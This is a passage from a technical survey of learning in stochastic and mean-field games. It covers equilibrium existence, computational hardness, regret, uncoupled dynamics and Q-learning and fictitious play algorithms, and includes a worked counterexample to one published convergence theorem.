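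The same distribution causes no trouble if $\theta=1/4$. The firm with quality $4^{10}$ then has about 1% of the market, and the one with quality $4^{20}$ has about 0.04%. So whether a tail is light enough depends on how strongly large states affect payoffs.

Adlakha and colleagues prove that if $\theta<1$, a mean-field equilibrium exists and all such equilibria have light tails. With $\theta=1/2$, moving from level 1 to level 2 raises $q^\theta$ by 0.41, but moving from 100 to 101 raises it by only 0.05, so the largest firms stop investing and slip back. If $\theta\ge1$, each further level is worth at least as much as the one before, and firms may keep investing at any size. The distribution may then never settle, and a few firms may take over the market. Adlakha and colleagues don't prove that this must happen, but they cite earlier examples in which an equilibrium exists but has a heavy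 tail, and the approximation fails.

Firms that learn from better rivals can also raise one another's quality without limit, even if $\theta<1$. To rule this out, Adlakha and colleagues require the spillovers to be weak enough that the quality of a firm that invests nothing falls on average.

The theorem excludes shocks that hit everyone at once. Suppose all players in the guessing game start in the same state and a single coin toss flips all their states together. They then always share one state, and remembering last round's payoff is worth 0.4 however many players there are. *Mean-Field Control with a Common Hidden State under Decentralized Observations* (2026) studies a team whose members each get their own noisy signal of one shared hidden state. Independent noise averages out as the team grows, but the randomness of the shared state doesn't. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026),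 a monograph on such teams, describes a central challenge under partial observation, which is to find a summary of past observations that is sufficient for choosing actions and to learn it while keeping common and private information separate.

### When players can see the crowd

If each player sees its own state and the distribution of everyone's states, a game with any finite number of players has an exact stationary equilibrium. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove this by adapting Fink's argument to strategies that depend only on that information. With twenty players and three possible states each, there are only 231 distributions, compared with about 3.5 billion joint states.

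The proof works because two joint states with the same distribution differ only in which of the other players is in which state, which doesn't matter if they all use the same strategy but can matter if their strategies differ. Suppose one of two rivals never leaves its current state, and the other moves to state 2 as soon as it can. If one is in state 1 and the other in state 2, a player who sees only the current distribution can't tell which is which. A player who remembers that the distribution was the same last round can tell that the rival in state 1 is the one that never moves, so memory is useful again.

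Checking an approximate equilibrium of this kind only requires looking at deviations that last a single round. *Mean-Field Games Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) shows that if no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ from such a deviation, no player can gain more than $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ from any deviation.

### Learning without seeing the whole crowd

Yongacoglu and colleagues also study players who don't know the payoff function or the transition kernel and can't see one another's actions. Each player gets a signal $y$, which could be everyone's state, its own state and the distribution of all players' states, its own state and a rough summary of that distribution, or its own state alone.

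Each player learns as if $y$ were the state of a Markov decision process that it faces alone. While everyone's strategy stays fixed, the player keeps two sets of estimates. $V(y)$ estimates what its current strategy earns, and $W(y,a)$ estimates what it could earn by choosing $a$ now and the best action in every later round. After receiving payoff $r$ and the next signal $y'$, it updates them:

$$V(y)\leftarrow V(y)+\tfrac1k\big[r+\gamma V(y')-V(y)\big],$$

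$$W(y,a)\leftarrow W(y,a)+\tfrac1k\big[r+\gamma\max_b W(y',b)-W(y,a)\big],$$

where $k$ counts how often the player has seen $y$, or taken $a$ after seeing $y$. Both estimates converge if every strategy gives every action some probability and the joint state can move between any two configurations without getting locked into a cycle.

A profile is a subjective ε-equilibrium if, for every player and every signal,

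$$V(y)\ge\max_a W(y,a)-\varepsilon,$$

with $V$ and $W$ at their limits. Each player then considers its strategy nearly optimal, given estimates that it can compute from its own data.

These estimates can be wrong. Suppose players in the guessing game see only their own state. Both guesses earn 0.5 on average after either signal, so every strategy passes the test with ε = 0, and any combination of strategies is a subjective equilibrium. But a player could gain by using its past payoffs. That gain shrinks as the number of players grows, so here having more players brings subjective equilibria closer to true ones.

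A player's estimates can also depend on its own strategy, because that strategy affects which hidden states tend to occur with each signal. An action may therefore look bad only because of the player's current strategy. The estimates are guaranteed to converge to the true values if players see everyone's state, or if they see the distribution of states and the others all use the same strategy.

Yongacoglu and colleagues give an algorithm that leads players to a subjective equilibrium:

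1. All players keep their strategies fixed for a long phase and update their estimates.
2. A player whose strategy passes the test, with a small allowance for estimation error, keeps it.
3. Any other player switches, with some probability, to a random strategy from a finite list.

If players see the distribution, the phases are long enough and the list is fine enough, then in every late enough phase the profile is a subjective ε-equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired. When players see only a summary of the crowd or only their own state, the guarantee also requires that a subjective equilibrium exists. Yongacoglu and colleagues leave open whether one does.

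The algorithm was tested on a model of an epidemic with 20 players. Each player is in bad, medium or good health, decides whether to go out, wait or seek care, and learns whether at least 35% of the players are in bad health. Across 250 runs, the share in a subjective equilibrium rose from 0 in the first phase to 74% in the eleventh and 84% in the twentieth. Each player had about $10^{22}$ strategies, so random search could succeed this quickly only because many strategies passed the test. The test was lenient because its ε was equivalent to a cost of 1 per round, while costs ranged from −5 to 13.

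Other methods aim at a true equilibrium but need more information or more structure. In *Learning controls in mean field games* (2026), players repeat the whole game, each time responding to the average of the crowd's past actions, and play converges to a Nash equilibrium. With a common shock, they must keep a separate average for each possible path of the shock. *Bayesian Learning of Parametric Mean Field Games with Common Noise* (2026) considers an observer who infers an unknown parameter of the game by watching the crowd's distribution over time. This requires the parameter to determine the crowd's equilibrium behavior, at least in terms of probabilities.

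Yongacoglu and colleagues describe a 2023 algorithm by Yardim and colleagues in which players see only their own states and may use different strategies while learning. It converges to the equilibrium of a modified game, and the larger the modification, the further this equilibrium may be from a mean-field equilibrium of the original game. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) aims for a true ε-equilibrium among players who see only their own data, meaning that no player could gain more than ε by deviating, even if that player remembered everything. It assumes that players don't affect one another's states and that a single function gives the amount each player would gain by changing strategy alone.

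## What stands in the way of learning an equilibrium?

The learning algorithms of the previous section either produce estimates that may be wrong or work only in games with special payoffs. Improving on them is hard for three reasons. An equilibrium can be too hard to compute even for someone who knows the whole game. As each player learns, the problem the others face keeps changing. A player who tries to predict the others may need beliefs that the play of rational opponents is bound to contradict.

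### Equilibria that are hard to compute

Suppose a map has $2^{100}$ junctions, each with at most one road in and one road out, so every road belongs to a line or a loop. You know one junction where a line starts, you can look up where the roads at any junction lead, and you want to find another end of a line. One must exist, because the line you know has a far end. But walking there could take about $2^{100}$ steps, and nobody knows a fast method that works on every such map. PPAD is the class of problems that a fast method for this puzzle would solve. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for it would also solve this puzzle.

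Two groups of computer scientists proved in the 2000s that finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game is PPAD-hard, even with two players. Etesami showed that stationary equilibria are at least as hard to find, even with independent chains. When each player has only one state, finding a stationary equilibrium amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game. Independence simplifies how the states move, but the difficulty comes from the payoffs, which still depend on every player's actions.

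Finding an equilibrium that treats the players well is harder still. *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games* (Asadi, Brice and Thejaswini, 2025) studies games in which players take turns and receive payoffs when the game ends. Deciding whether some stationary equilibrium gives every player a payoff within set limits is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The problem remains NP-hard even if small errors are allowed. In one five-player example, the only equilibria that meet the limits use probabilities that shrink like $2^{-2^n}$ as the game grows. At $n=20$, writing out such a probability takes more than a million binary digits.

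In one-shot games, a common way around the difficulty is to accept a weaker solution. Suppose a shared random device draws a list of actions $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$ and recommends to each player its part. The distribution $\pi$ is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action $b$:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r_i(a)\;\ge\;\sum_a \pi(a)\,r_i(b,a_{-i})\qquad\text{for every } i \text{ and } b.$$

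The public coin that gave the two friends 1.5 each is such an equilibrium, since a friend who always chose the opera or always chose the match would earn at most 1. The conditions are linear in $\pi$, so a linear program finds a solution quickly. A Nash equilibrium also requires the players to randomise independently, which makes the problem nonlinear.

In a stochastic game, a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium has one such distribution for each state, and a player deviates by committing to a whole strategy. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, prove that finding even an approximate one is PPAD-hard with two players and a discount factor of 1/2. Their proof uses games in which only one player's action matters in each state. Correlation has no effect in these games, so every coarse correlated equilibrium gives a Nash equilibrium.

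The rest of the proof builds a circuit out of states. Suppose player 1 chooses "yes" with probability $p$ in state A, and player 2 then gets 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. In state B, player 2 can take 0.15 at once or move to A. Moving is worth $0.5p$, so player 2 moves when $p$ is above 0.3 and takes the 0.15 when it is below. Player 2 is therefore comparing $p$ with 0.3, much as the players in Levy's deterministic example do. Other small groups of states do arithmetic on probabilities. The circuit's outputs can feed back into its inputs, so nobody can compute the values one after another, and finding values that satisfy every part at once is PPAD-hard.

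This settles the case where the equilibrium conditions must hold from every state. For conditions that need to hold only on average over the starting state, Daskalakis and colleagues prove hardness when the permitted error shrinks as the number of states grows. Their hardness result for a fixed error relied on a conjecture called PCP for PPAD. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof of a PCP theorem for PPAD, listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026).

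The problem is hard even when players don't take turns. In *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games with a Single Controller*, Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) prove the same hardness for games in which one player controls all the transitions and both players affect the payoffs. The problem becomes easy if only the others affect the payoffs, because they can solve a one-shot game in each state and the controller can then solve a Markov decision process.

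Strategies that can depend on the round avoid the loop in the circuit. With a discount factor of 1/2, payoffs after the seventh round carry less than 1% of the total weight, so the players can ignore them. A linear program finds a coarse correlated equilibrium for round seven in each state. Its payoffs enter the one-shot games of round six, and so on back to round one. Each round depends only on later rounds, which are already solved. A stationary rule must be the same in every round, so the future payoffs used to compute it depend on the rule itself.

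Private information makes computation far harder. Suppose two rescuers share a score, each get one of two private signals in each of ten rounds, and can't see each other's choices. A rule must name a door for each of the $2+4+\dots+1024=2046$ possible lists of signals, so each rescuer has $2^{2046}$ rules that never randomise. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that deciding whether two partners like these can reach a given score is complete for NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to check. NEXP-complete problems are known to lack fast algorithms, which nobody has proved for PPAD-hard problems.

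Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that when a game has no last round, no algorithm can always decide whether even a single player who doesn't see the state can earn more than a given amount. If later payoffs are discounted, an algorithm can still approximate the best payoff, because late rounds add little to the total.

### Each learner changes the others' problem

Shapley's method of repeatedly updating values can cycle when the players' interests aren't opposed. Martin Zinkevich, Amy Greenwald and Michael Littman gave an example in 2005 with two states, each controlled by a different player, and a discount factor of 3/4.

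| State | Who chooses | Choice | Payoffs to players 1 and 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | player 1 | stay | 1, 0 | A |
| A | player 1 | leave | 0, 3 | B |
| B | player 2 | stay | 3, 1 | B |
| B | player 2 | leave | 0, 0 | A |

If player 2 stays in B, player 1 wants to leave A. If player 1 leaves A, player 2 wants to return to A to collect 3 again. But then player 1 would rather stay in A, so player 2 would rather stay in B. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 leaves A with probability 2/3 and player 2 leaves B with probability 5/12.

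The computation starts from values of 0 and lets each player choose its better action at every step. It settles into a five-step cycle in which Player 1's value in state A moves between about 5.2 and 6.8, though it is 4 in the stationary equilibrium. If the cycle's five pairs of choices are played in reverse order, they do form an equilibrium, but one in which play depends on the date.

Learning the values wouldn't be enough to find the stationary equilibrium. In state A, both choices are worth 4 to player 1, so player 1 has no reason to leave with probability exactly 2/3. The equilibrium requires that probability because it makes player 2 indifferent between its choices. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that two such games can have the same equilibrium value for every choice but different equilibrium probabilities.

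Players can also fail to learn an equilibrium when each follows the gradient of their own payoff. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) cites games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs in which such players need not approach an equilibrium even when they start close to it.

### What low regret guarantees

A player can also judge its choices against what the others actually did. Over $T$ rounds of a one-shot game, player $i$'s regret per round is

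$$R_i=\max_b\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T r_i(b,a_{-i}^t)-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T r_i(a^t),$$

the amount by which the best fixed action in hindsight would have beaten the actions it took. Charpentier, Élie and Remlinger (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning in Economics and Finance*, trace this measure to work by Herbert Robbins in 1952. Some learning rules push regret towards 0 whatever the others do, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, even for a player who sees only its own payoffs. One simple kind favours actions that have earned more so far and keeps trying the rest.

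If all players have regret of at most ε, their past play is a coarse correlated equilibrium up to ε. The random device can pick one of the past rounds, each with equal probability, and recommend what the players did in it. A player who always plays action $b$ instead of following the recommendation then gains exactly the difference in the formula. When the players' interests are opposite, each player's average mix is also optimal up to 2ε, although the mixes that players use from round to round may keep circling.

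In other games the guarantee is weak. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors repeatedly play rock, then paper, then scissors, in step with each other. Any fixed choice would have won, lost and tied equally often, so neither player has any regret. But each could win every round by playing the next move in the cycle instead. A correlated equilibrium rules this out, because no player can gain by deviating even after seeing its own recommendation.

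Correlated equilibria are also easy to compute in small one-shot games, but not in general. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding one of manageable size is PPAD-hard when each player chooses a point in a polytope and payoffs are linear in each player's own choice. The virtual game of players with independent chains has this form, but the hard examples use specially built polytopes, so the result doesn't show that the virtual game is equally hard.

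In a stochastic game, the comparison in the regret formula can be misleading because another strategy would have led to other states, where the rivals would have acted differently. The problem is milder if one player controls all the transitions, because the others' strategies then don't affect how often each state occurs and the controller can choose an occupancy measure directly. Farina and colleagues note that players can reach low regret efficiently in this case.

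The players reach a coarse correlated equilibrium in which one initial draw picks a stationary strategy for everyone. This need not be a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium, which uses a fresh draw in each round. A single draw can determine whether the two friends always go to the opera when it rains and the match when it's dry, or always do the reverse. Fresh draws can't link their choice on rainy days to their choice on dry days.

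### Not knowing the others' payoffs

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) show in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that a lack of information alone can prevent convergence. They call a learning process uncoupled if each player's adjustments depend on everyone's current strategies and that player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. The adjustments don't have to be sensible.

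One of their examples has three players who each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Player $i$ gets $a_i$ for heads against tails, 1 for tails against heads, and 0 for a match. It is indifferent between heads and tails if the player it wants to differ from chooses heads with probability $x$, where $a_i(1-x)=x$, so $x=a_i/(1+a_i)$. Player 1's equilibrium probability of heads therefore depends on player 3's payoff $a_3$. If all the $a_i$ are 1, everyone plays heads with probability 1/2. If $a_3$ rises to 1.1, player 1's probability rises to 0.524 and the others' stay at 1/2.

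Suppose an uncoupled process converged in every such game. When $a_3=1.1$, player 1 must stay at its equilibrium probability of 0.524 while the others are at 1/2. When $a_3=1$, player 1's equilibrium probability is 1/2, but it has the same payoffs and sees the same strategies, so it must still stay at 0.524. The same argument works for each player and any probability near 1/2, so when $a_3=1$, a player slightly away from 1/2 never moves back while the others are at 1/2.

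Near the equilibrium, a matrix of partial derivatives describes how the strategies move. Hart and Mas-Colell require all its eigenvalues to have negative real parts, so that small disturbances die out. The eigenvalues would then have a negative sum, but their sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries, which measure how each player's own error affects its own adjustment. These entries are all 0 because, as *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) explains, a player can't tell its own game from nearby ones in which it should play differently.

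The theorem covers smooth, deterministic processes that respond only to current strategies. It applies to any family that includes all games close to the example, and so to stochastic games in general. Uncoupled processes can still reach correlated equilibria, and they can reach Nash equilibria in special families of games, such as zero-sum games, where a player can infer the opponent's payoffs from their own.

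In some games, learning can fail even when players know everyone's payoffs. In *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026) study continuous, deterministic updating rules that leave every equilibrium where it is. If the set of equilibria contains a separate loop, no such rule can draw all starting points steadily towards the set. The rule would have to press the starting points, which form a solid box, onto the loop without moving the loop, which is like shrinking a drumhead onto its rim without tearing it.

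The example is a zero-sum game in which each player picks three numbers between 0 and 1 and payoffs are quadratic. Its equilibria are local, meaning that no small change gives a player a first-order gain. They form a six-edged loop plus one isolated point. The barrier does not apply to learning rules that randomise or jump, and it may not apply to rules that aim for one chosen equilibrium.

### Predicting a rational opponent

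A player could start with beliefs about the others' strategies, update them by Bayes' rule and always play a best reply. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who do this in a repeated game eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium. Their main condition, called a grain of truth, is that each player initially gives the others' actual strategies positive probability.

Even a small grain of truth is enough to make a player's forecasts nearly right in most rounds of a long game. If a player gives the rival's true strategy a probability of 0.001, the player's forecasts give any sequence of the rival's actions at least 0.001 times its true probability. The expected logarithm of the ratio of true to forecast probabilities, summed over all rounds, is therefore at most $\ln 1000\approx6.9$. With two possible actions, each forecast that misses by 0.1 or more adds at least $2\times0.1^2=0.02$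 to this sum, so on average there are at most about 345 such rounds, however long the game lasts. After those rounds, the players are replying optimally to forecasts that are nearly right.

The obstacle is that players' initial beliefs may rule out the strategies their opponents actually use. In matching pennies, suppose each player believes that the other chooses heads with an unknown but fixed probability. The best reply is to track which side the other has chosen more often and respond to that side. Both players then base their choices on past play, which each had assumed the other would not do. If they widen their beliefs to include opponents who count past choices, the best reply becomes a strategy that outwits such opponents, and this may lie outside the wider set too. John Nachbar proved in 1997 that in many repeated games, if players can learn to predict a rich enough set of strategies,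 their own best replies fall outside that set.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a related obstacle in 2001 for players who don't know each other's payoffs. If a small private random amount is added to each payoff in matching pennies, exact ties between actions have probability 0, so a player who maximises has no reason to randomise. Player 1 would match any choice it could predict, and player 2 would avoid the match if it could predict player 1's choice, so they can't both predict correctly. Foster and Young proved that, whatever learning rules such players use, some forecasts remain badly wrong a positive share of the time.

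Harsanyi's lottery can supply the grain of truth. If each player has finitely many types and everyone knows how each type plays, then players' prior beliefs give the true strategies positive probability. But players who know how every type plays, and reply optimally, are already in an equilibrium of the larger game that includes the lottery. This account explains how players learn one another's types, but not how they came to play those strategies.

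### Ways around the obstacles

One option is to restrict the payoffs, for example by assuming that the players' interests are opposed or that the game has a potential function, which records each player's gain when only that player changes strategy. The learning algorithms in the next sections mostly depend on restrictions like these.

Another is to aim for a weaker kind of equilibrium. A coarse correlated equilibrium that depends on the date is easy to compute, and Daskalakis and colleagues give an algorithm that learns one when the players don't know the game. The amount of data it needs grows with the largest number of actions any player has, not with the number of joint actions.

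A third option is random search. The abstract of *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, by Hart and Mas-Colell, reports that uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can almost surely reach an equilibrium in which no one randomises, if one exists. In one such rule, each player repeats its action if no one changed action between the last two rounds and its own action was a best reply, and otherwise chooses at random. Once players play such an equilibrium twice in a row, they play it forever. With ten players, two actions each and one such equilibrium, two random draws in a row both hit it with probability $2^{-20}$, so the search can take about a million rounds.

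*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) applies random search to stochastic games. Its algorithm resembles that of Yongacoglu and colleagues, except that each player tests a belief about the others' strategies, redraws it if it fails, and plays an approximate best reply to it. A player whose belief passes the test occasionally redraws it anyway, with a probability that depends on how much the player expects to earn.

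## How can players learn when the state is public but payoffs and rivals are not?

The two shops of the first section see the same sales ranking every day, but neither knows how its prices will move the ranking or what the other shop earns. A shop without a rival could use Q-learning, which the players of the mean-field games used to estimate what each action could earn. The shop keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$, and after every round it moves the estimate for the action it took part of the way towards a target, which is the payoff just received plus $\gamma$ times the best estimate in the next state. With $\gamma=0.9$, a payoff of 1 and a best estimate of 6 in the next state, the target is 6.4, and a step size of 0.1 moves an estimate of 5 to 5.14. John Tsitsiklis proved in 1994 that the estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1 if the player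 tries every action in every state infinitely often and, for each action in each state, the step sizes add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as with 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. As Ozdaglar and colleagues explain, if no error exceeds $D$, averaging removes the noise and eventually leaves errors of little more than $\gamma D$. Repeating the argument with each smaller bound shows that the errors shrink to zero.

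### Two Q-learners at once

With two learners, each shop's best price depends on a rival that keeps changing. Even so, Medhin, Papanicolaou and Zrida (2023), in *Partial-Information Q-Learning for General Two-Player Stochastic Games*, state a theorem that in every two-player game with finitely many states and actions, the Q-learning estimates converge and, along some sequence of dates, the strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium. Each player sees the state, its own action and its own payoff, and estimates values only for its own actions. It always plays an action with the highest estimate, and may randomize if several tie. The theorem assumes bounded payoffs and the usual conditions on the step sizes for every action in every state.

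Matching pennies is a counterexample to this theorem. The game has one state, and each round one player wins 1 and the other loses 1. Suppose each player updates its estimate for each side of the coin with steps of 1/2, 1/3 and so on. For almost all initial estimates, a player's two estimates never tie exactly, so each player always picks one side with certainty. A player who keeps losing with heads lowers its estimate for heads until tails looks better, so both players use both sides infinitely often, and the theorem's conditions hold. But whichever sides they pick in a round, the loser would gain by switching. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each side with probability 1/2, and no sequence of certain choices converges to that.

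The proof by Medhin and colleagues fails because a finite sum of squared changes does not guarantee that the estimates converge. The sequence $\sin(\ln t)$ meets this condition, yet it swings between −1 and 1 forever. They also compare the estimates with a second set that takes full steps at every date, but subtract the two as if both took the same small steps. These objections come from checking the argument, not from a published critique.

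The impossibility results of the previous section are not enough on their own to reject the theorem. Hart and Mas-Colell's result covers smooth learning rules, but these players jump between actions. The hardness results only rule out fast convergence. Medhin and colleagues correctly prove that the strategies are an equilibrium if both players' estimates are accurate and both reply optimally to them. The algorithm may well reach an equilibrium when one without randomisation exists. In their randomly generated test game, player 2's payoff was 80% player 1's payoff and 20% independent noise, so the players mostly wanted the same thing.

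### Quick beliefs and slow values in zero-sum games

A player who sees its rival's actions can try to predict them. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player assumes the other draws its action from a fixed distribution, estimates that distribution from past frequencies, and plays a best reply. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the frequencies converge to an equilibrium when players repeat the same zero-sum game. Shapley showed in 1964 that they may not converge in other games. In his example, player 1 wants to match player 2's choice among three actions, while player 2 wants to be one action ahead. The players cycle through the actions in ever longer runs, so the frequencies never converge.

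Ozdaglar and colleagues describe an extension to stochastic games. Player $i$ keeps a separate belief $b_i(\cdot\mid s)$ about the rival's action in each state, along with an estimate $Q_i(s,a)$ for each pair of actions $a$. On the $k$-th visit to $s$, it plays a best reply to these and then updates both:

$$b_i(c\mid s)\leftarrow b_i(c\mid s)+\beta_k^{\text{fast}}\big[\mathbf 1\{\text{rival chose }c\}-b_i(c\mid s)\big],$$

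$$Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow Q_i(s,a)+\beta_k^{\text{slow}}\Big[r_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_i(s')-Q_i(s,a)\Big].$$

Here $v_i(s')$ is the most that player $i$ expects to get in $s'$, given its current belief and estimates. Both steps shrink to 0, and the ratio of the slow step to the fast step must also go to 0. With $\beta_k^{\text{fast}}=(k+1)^{-0.6}$ and $\beta_k^{\text{slow}}=(k+1)^{-1}$, the fast step is about 16 times as large as the slow step after a thousand visits and about 250 times as large after a million.

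If both steps shrank at the same rate, the payoffs of the one-shot game in each state would change as quickly as the players' beliefs, but Robinson's theorem assumes the payoffs are fixed. Each player also computes its estimates from its own beliefs, so $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ need not add up to 0 during learning, even though the true payoffs do. Fictitious play can fail in games that aren't zero-sum.

Updating the values slowly solves both problems. Let $D$ be the largest absolute value of $Q_1+Q_2$ over all states and actions. While the estimates barely move, the beliefs adjust until $v_1+v_2$ lies between $-D$ and slightly more than $D$ in every state. Since $r_1+r_2=0$, the estimates then move towards values whose sum is $\gamma$ times an average of $v_1+v_2$, which is at most slightly more than $\gamma D$ in absolute value. Therefore $D$ shrinks to 0, the one-shot games become zero-sum, and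 the value updates become a slow version of Shapley's operator.

Muhammed Sayin and colleagues proved in 2020 that, with these steps, the beliefs and estimates converge with probability 1 to a stationary equilibrium of any finite discounted zero-sum game, provided every state comes up infinitely often. The players needn't know that the game is zero-sum. They would need to know this for Michael Littman's older minimax-Q learning, in which each player applies Shapley's operator to its estimates by solving a one-shot zero-sum game at every step. But with fictitious play, only the beliefs reach the equilibrium. In each round a player still picks a best reply, usually with certainty, so an opponent who knew the rule could predict it.

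Players who don't know their payoffs or the transition kernel can replace the sum in the second update with the payoff they received and the value of the state that followed, as in Q-learning. To keep trying every action, they choose at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$. The error in the values is then eventually at most

$$\varepsilon\,D_0\,\frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad D_0=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_i\max_{s,a}|r_i(s,a)|.$$

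The guarantee is weak for patient players. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the error bound is about $4{,}200\,\varepsilon$. To guarantee an error of at most 1, when total payoffs can reach 10, players would have to experiment in at most one round in 4,200.

### When rivals' actions are hidden too

A player who can't see the rival's actions can still estimate what each of its own actions earns on average. If it takes an action only 10% of the time, its estimate for that action will lag behind the others. One remedy is to divide each update by the probability of the action taken, which makes this action's updates ten times as large and moves all the estimates at the same average speed. This requires every action to have positive probability, which players can ensure by choosing action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\hat u(a)/\varepsilon}$, where $\hat u(a)$ is its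 estimated payoff. A small $\varepsilon$ puts nearly all the weight on the action with the highest estimated payoff. Ozdaglar and colleagues describe this approach and report convergence for zero-sum stochastic games in which players don't know that they have an opponent.

Zhu, Tembine and Başar (2011), in *Heterogeneous Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Incomplete Information*, let the two players use different rules. For example, one player might move its strategy gradually towards the mix just described, while the other uses a rule without payoff estimates, which raises the probability of the action just taken in proportion to its payoff. If that action had probability 0.4 and gave a payoff of 2, a step of 0.1 raises its probability by $0.1\times2\times(1-0.4)=0.12$. By itself, this second rule can get stuck, because an action whose probability reaches 0 is never played again.

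Zhu and colleagues prove that several such pairs of rules converge to an ε-equilibrium if every action starts with positive probability and one player learns much faster than the other. The fast player then stays close to its best reply, so the slow player adjusts as if its rival had already responded. In a simulated contest between a network's attacker and defender, both players used the first rule. After 8,000 rounds, player 1 estimated that its two actions were worth 2.589 and 2.607, close to the equilibrium value of 2.6.

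This result covers only stochastic games whose state is drawn independently each round and unaffected by actions, and its strategies ignore the state. If the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability and player 2 pays 1 whenever player 1's action matches it, player 1 can earn 1 per round by looking at the state but only 0.5 on average by ignoring it. The ε-equilibrium is therefore an equilibrium only among strategies that ignore the state, which suits players who can't see it.

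*Distributed Strategic Learning with Application to Network Security*, by Zhu, Tembine and Başar, extends the approach to games that aren't zero-sum, with players who switch at random between rules and sometimes sit out a round. On average, the strategies then follow a blend of the paths the rules would produce separately. The paper proves convergence only for special classes, such as games with two actions per player and potential games. When two players have two actions each, a pair of probabilities describes their strategies, so the possible strategies form a square. If both players use the first rule with quickly updated payoff estimates, any region of this square shrinks as the strategies in it change, so the path can't form a loop. Shapley's example, in which the strategies do cycle, needs three actions.

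### Taking turns to estimate and to switch

Players can also deal with changing rivals by all keeping their strategies fixed for a phase at a time, as in the mean-field algorithm described earlier. Gürdal Arslan and Serdar Yüksel published an algorithm of this kind in 2017 for players who all see the state. Players use stationary strategies that don't randomise, apart from occasional experiments. At the end of a phase, a dissatisfied player either keeps its strategy, with some fixed probability, or switches to a best reply rather than searching at random.

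Without that chance of staying put, the two friends could miss each other forever. If one goes to the opera and the other to the match, each friend's best reply is to go where the other went, so they would swap places after every phase.

In weakly acyclic games, the method reaches an equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired. A game is weakly acyclic if, from any profile of deterministic strategies, some sequence of best replies by one player at a time leads to an equilibrium. Such a sequence always has some chance of occurring, so it eventually occurs. The two-state game of Zinkevich and colleagues from the previous section isn't weakly acyclic, because its best replies only form a cycle, which the players would follow forever.

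Even when the method works, players may reach a poor equilibrium. Suppose two partners share a payoff of 10 if both adopt a new technology, 1 if both keep the old one, and 0 if they differ. Keeping the old one is an equilibrium because a partner who switches alone gets 0. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021) address this problem in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*. In their method, each player remembers its results from a limited number of recent phases and uses them to estimate the best result it could get. A partner who has recently received 10 therefore keeps experimenting when it gets 1. They prove that play converges, in a probabilistic sense, to the best joint strategy in teams and in games where all players prefer the same joint strategies to all others, even though players don't see one another's actions.

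The same three authors later studied ε-satisficing paths, which are sequences of strategy profiles with only one restriction: a player whose strategy is within ε of a best reply must keep it. Any other player is dissatisfied and may switch to any strategy, even a worse one. In matching pennies, suppose player 1 wants to match and plays heads, while player 2 wants to mismatch and plays tails. Player 1 is dissatisfied and switches to playing heads with probability 0.4. Now player 2 would do better with heads, and player 1, still facing tails, would do better to play tails every time. Both are dissatisfied, so both may switch to tossing a fair coin, which is the equilibrium.

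Yongacoglu and colleagues proved that such a path to an ε-equilibrium exists in every two-player stochastic game and in symmetric games with any number of players. For symmetric games they also gave an algorithm that reaches an ε-equilibrium with high probability. In 2024, they and Lacra Pavel proved that every finite one-shot game has such paths to an exact equilibrium. But finding the path can take even longer than the random search of the previous section. With ten states, two actions and probabilities rounded to the nearest tenth, two players looking for a single ε-equilibrium would both find it in the same phase about once in $7\times10^{20}$ tries.

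### Potential functions and small steps

Players can move gradually, without phases of random search, if their interests are sufficiently aligned. A game is a Markov α-potential game if there is one function $\Psi$ of the strategy profile such that, whenever a single player $i$ switches from $\sigma_i$ to another stationary strategy $\tau_i$,

$$\Big|\big[V_i(\tau_i,\sigma_{-i})-V_i(\sigma)\big]-\big[\Psi(\tau_i,\sigma_{-i})-\Psi(\sigma)\big]\Big|\le\alpha .$$

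When $\alpha=0$, the game is a Markov potential game. Suppose two drivers choose between two roads, and a trip takes one hour on an empty road and three on a shared one. Let $\Psi$ be 0 if they choose different roads and −2 if they share. A driver who leaves a shared road saves two hours, and $\Psi$ rises by 2. If the state is the weather, which the drivers don't affect, the discounted sum of such functions is a potential for the whole game. If traffic wears out the roads, a driver's choice also affects later travel times, and the potential may be only approximate.

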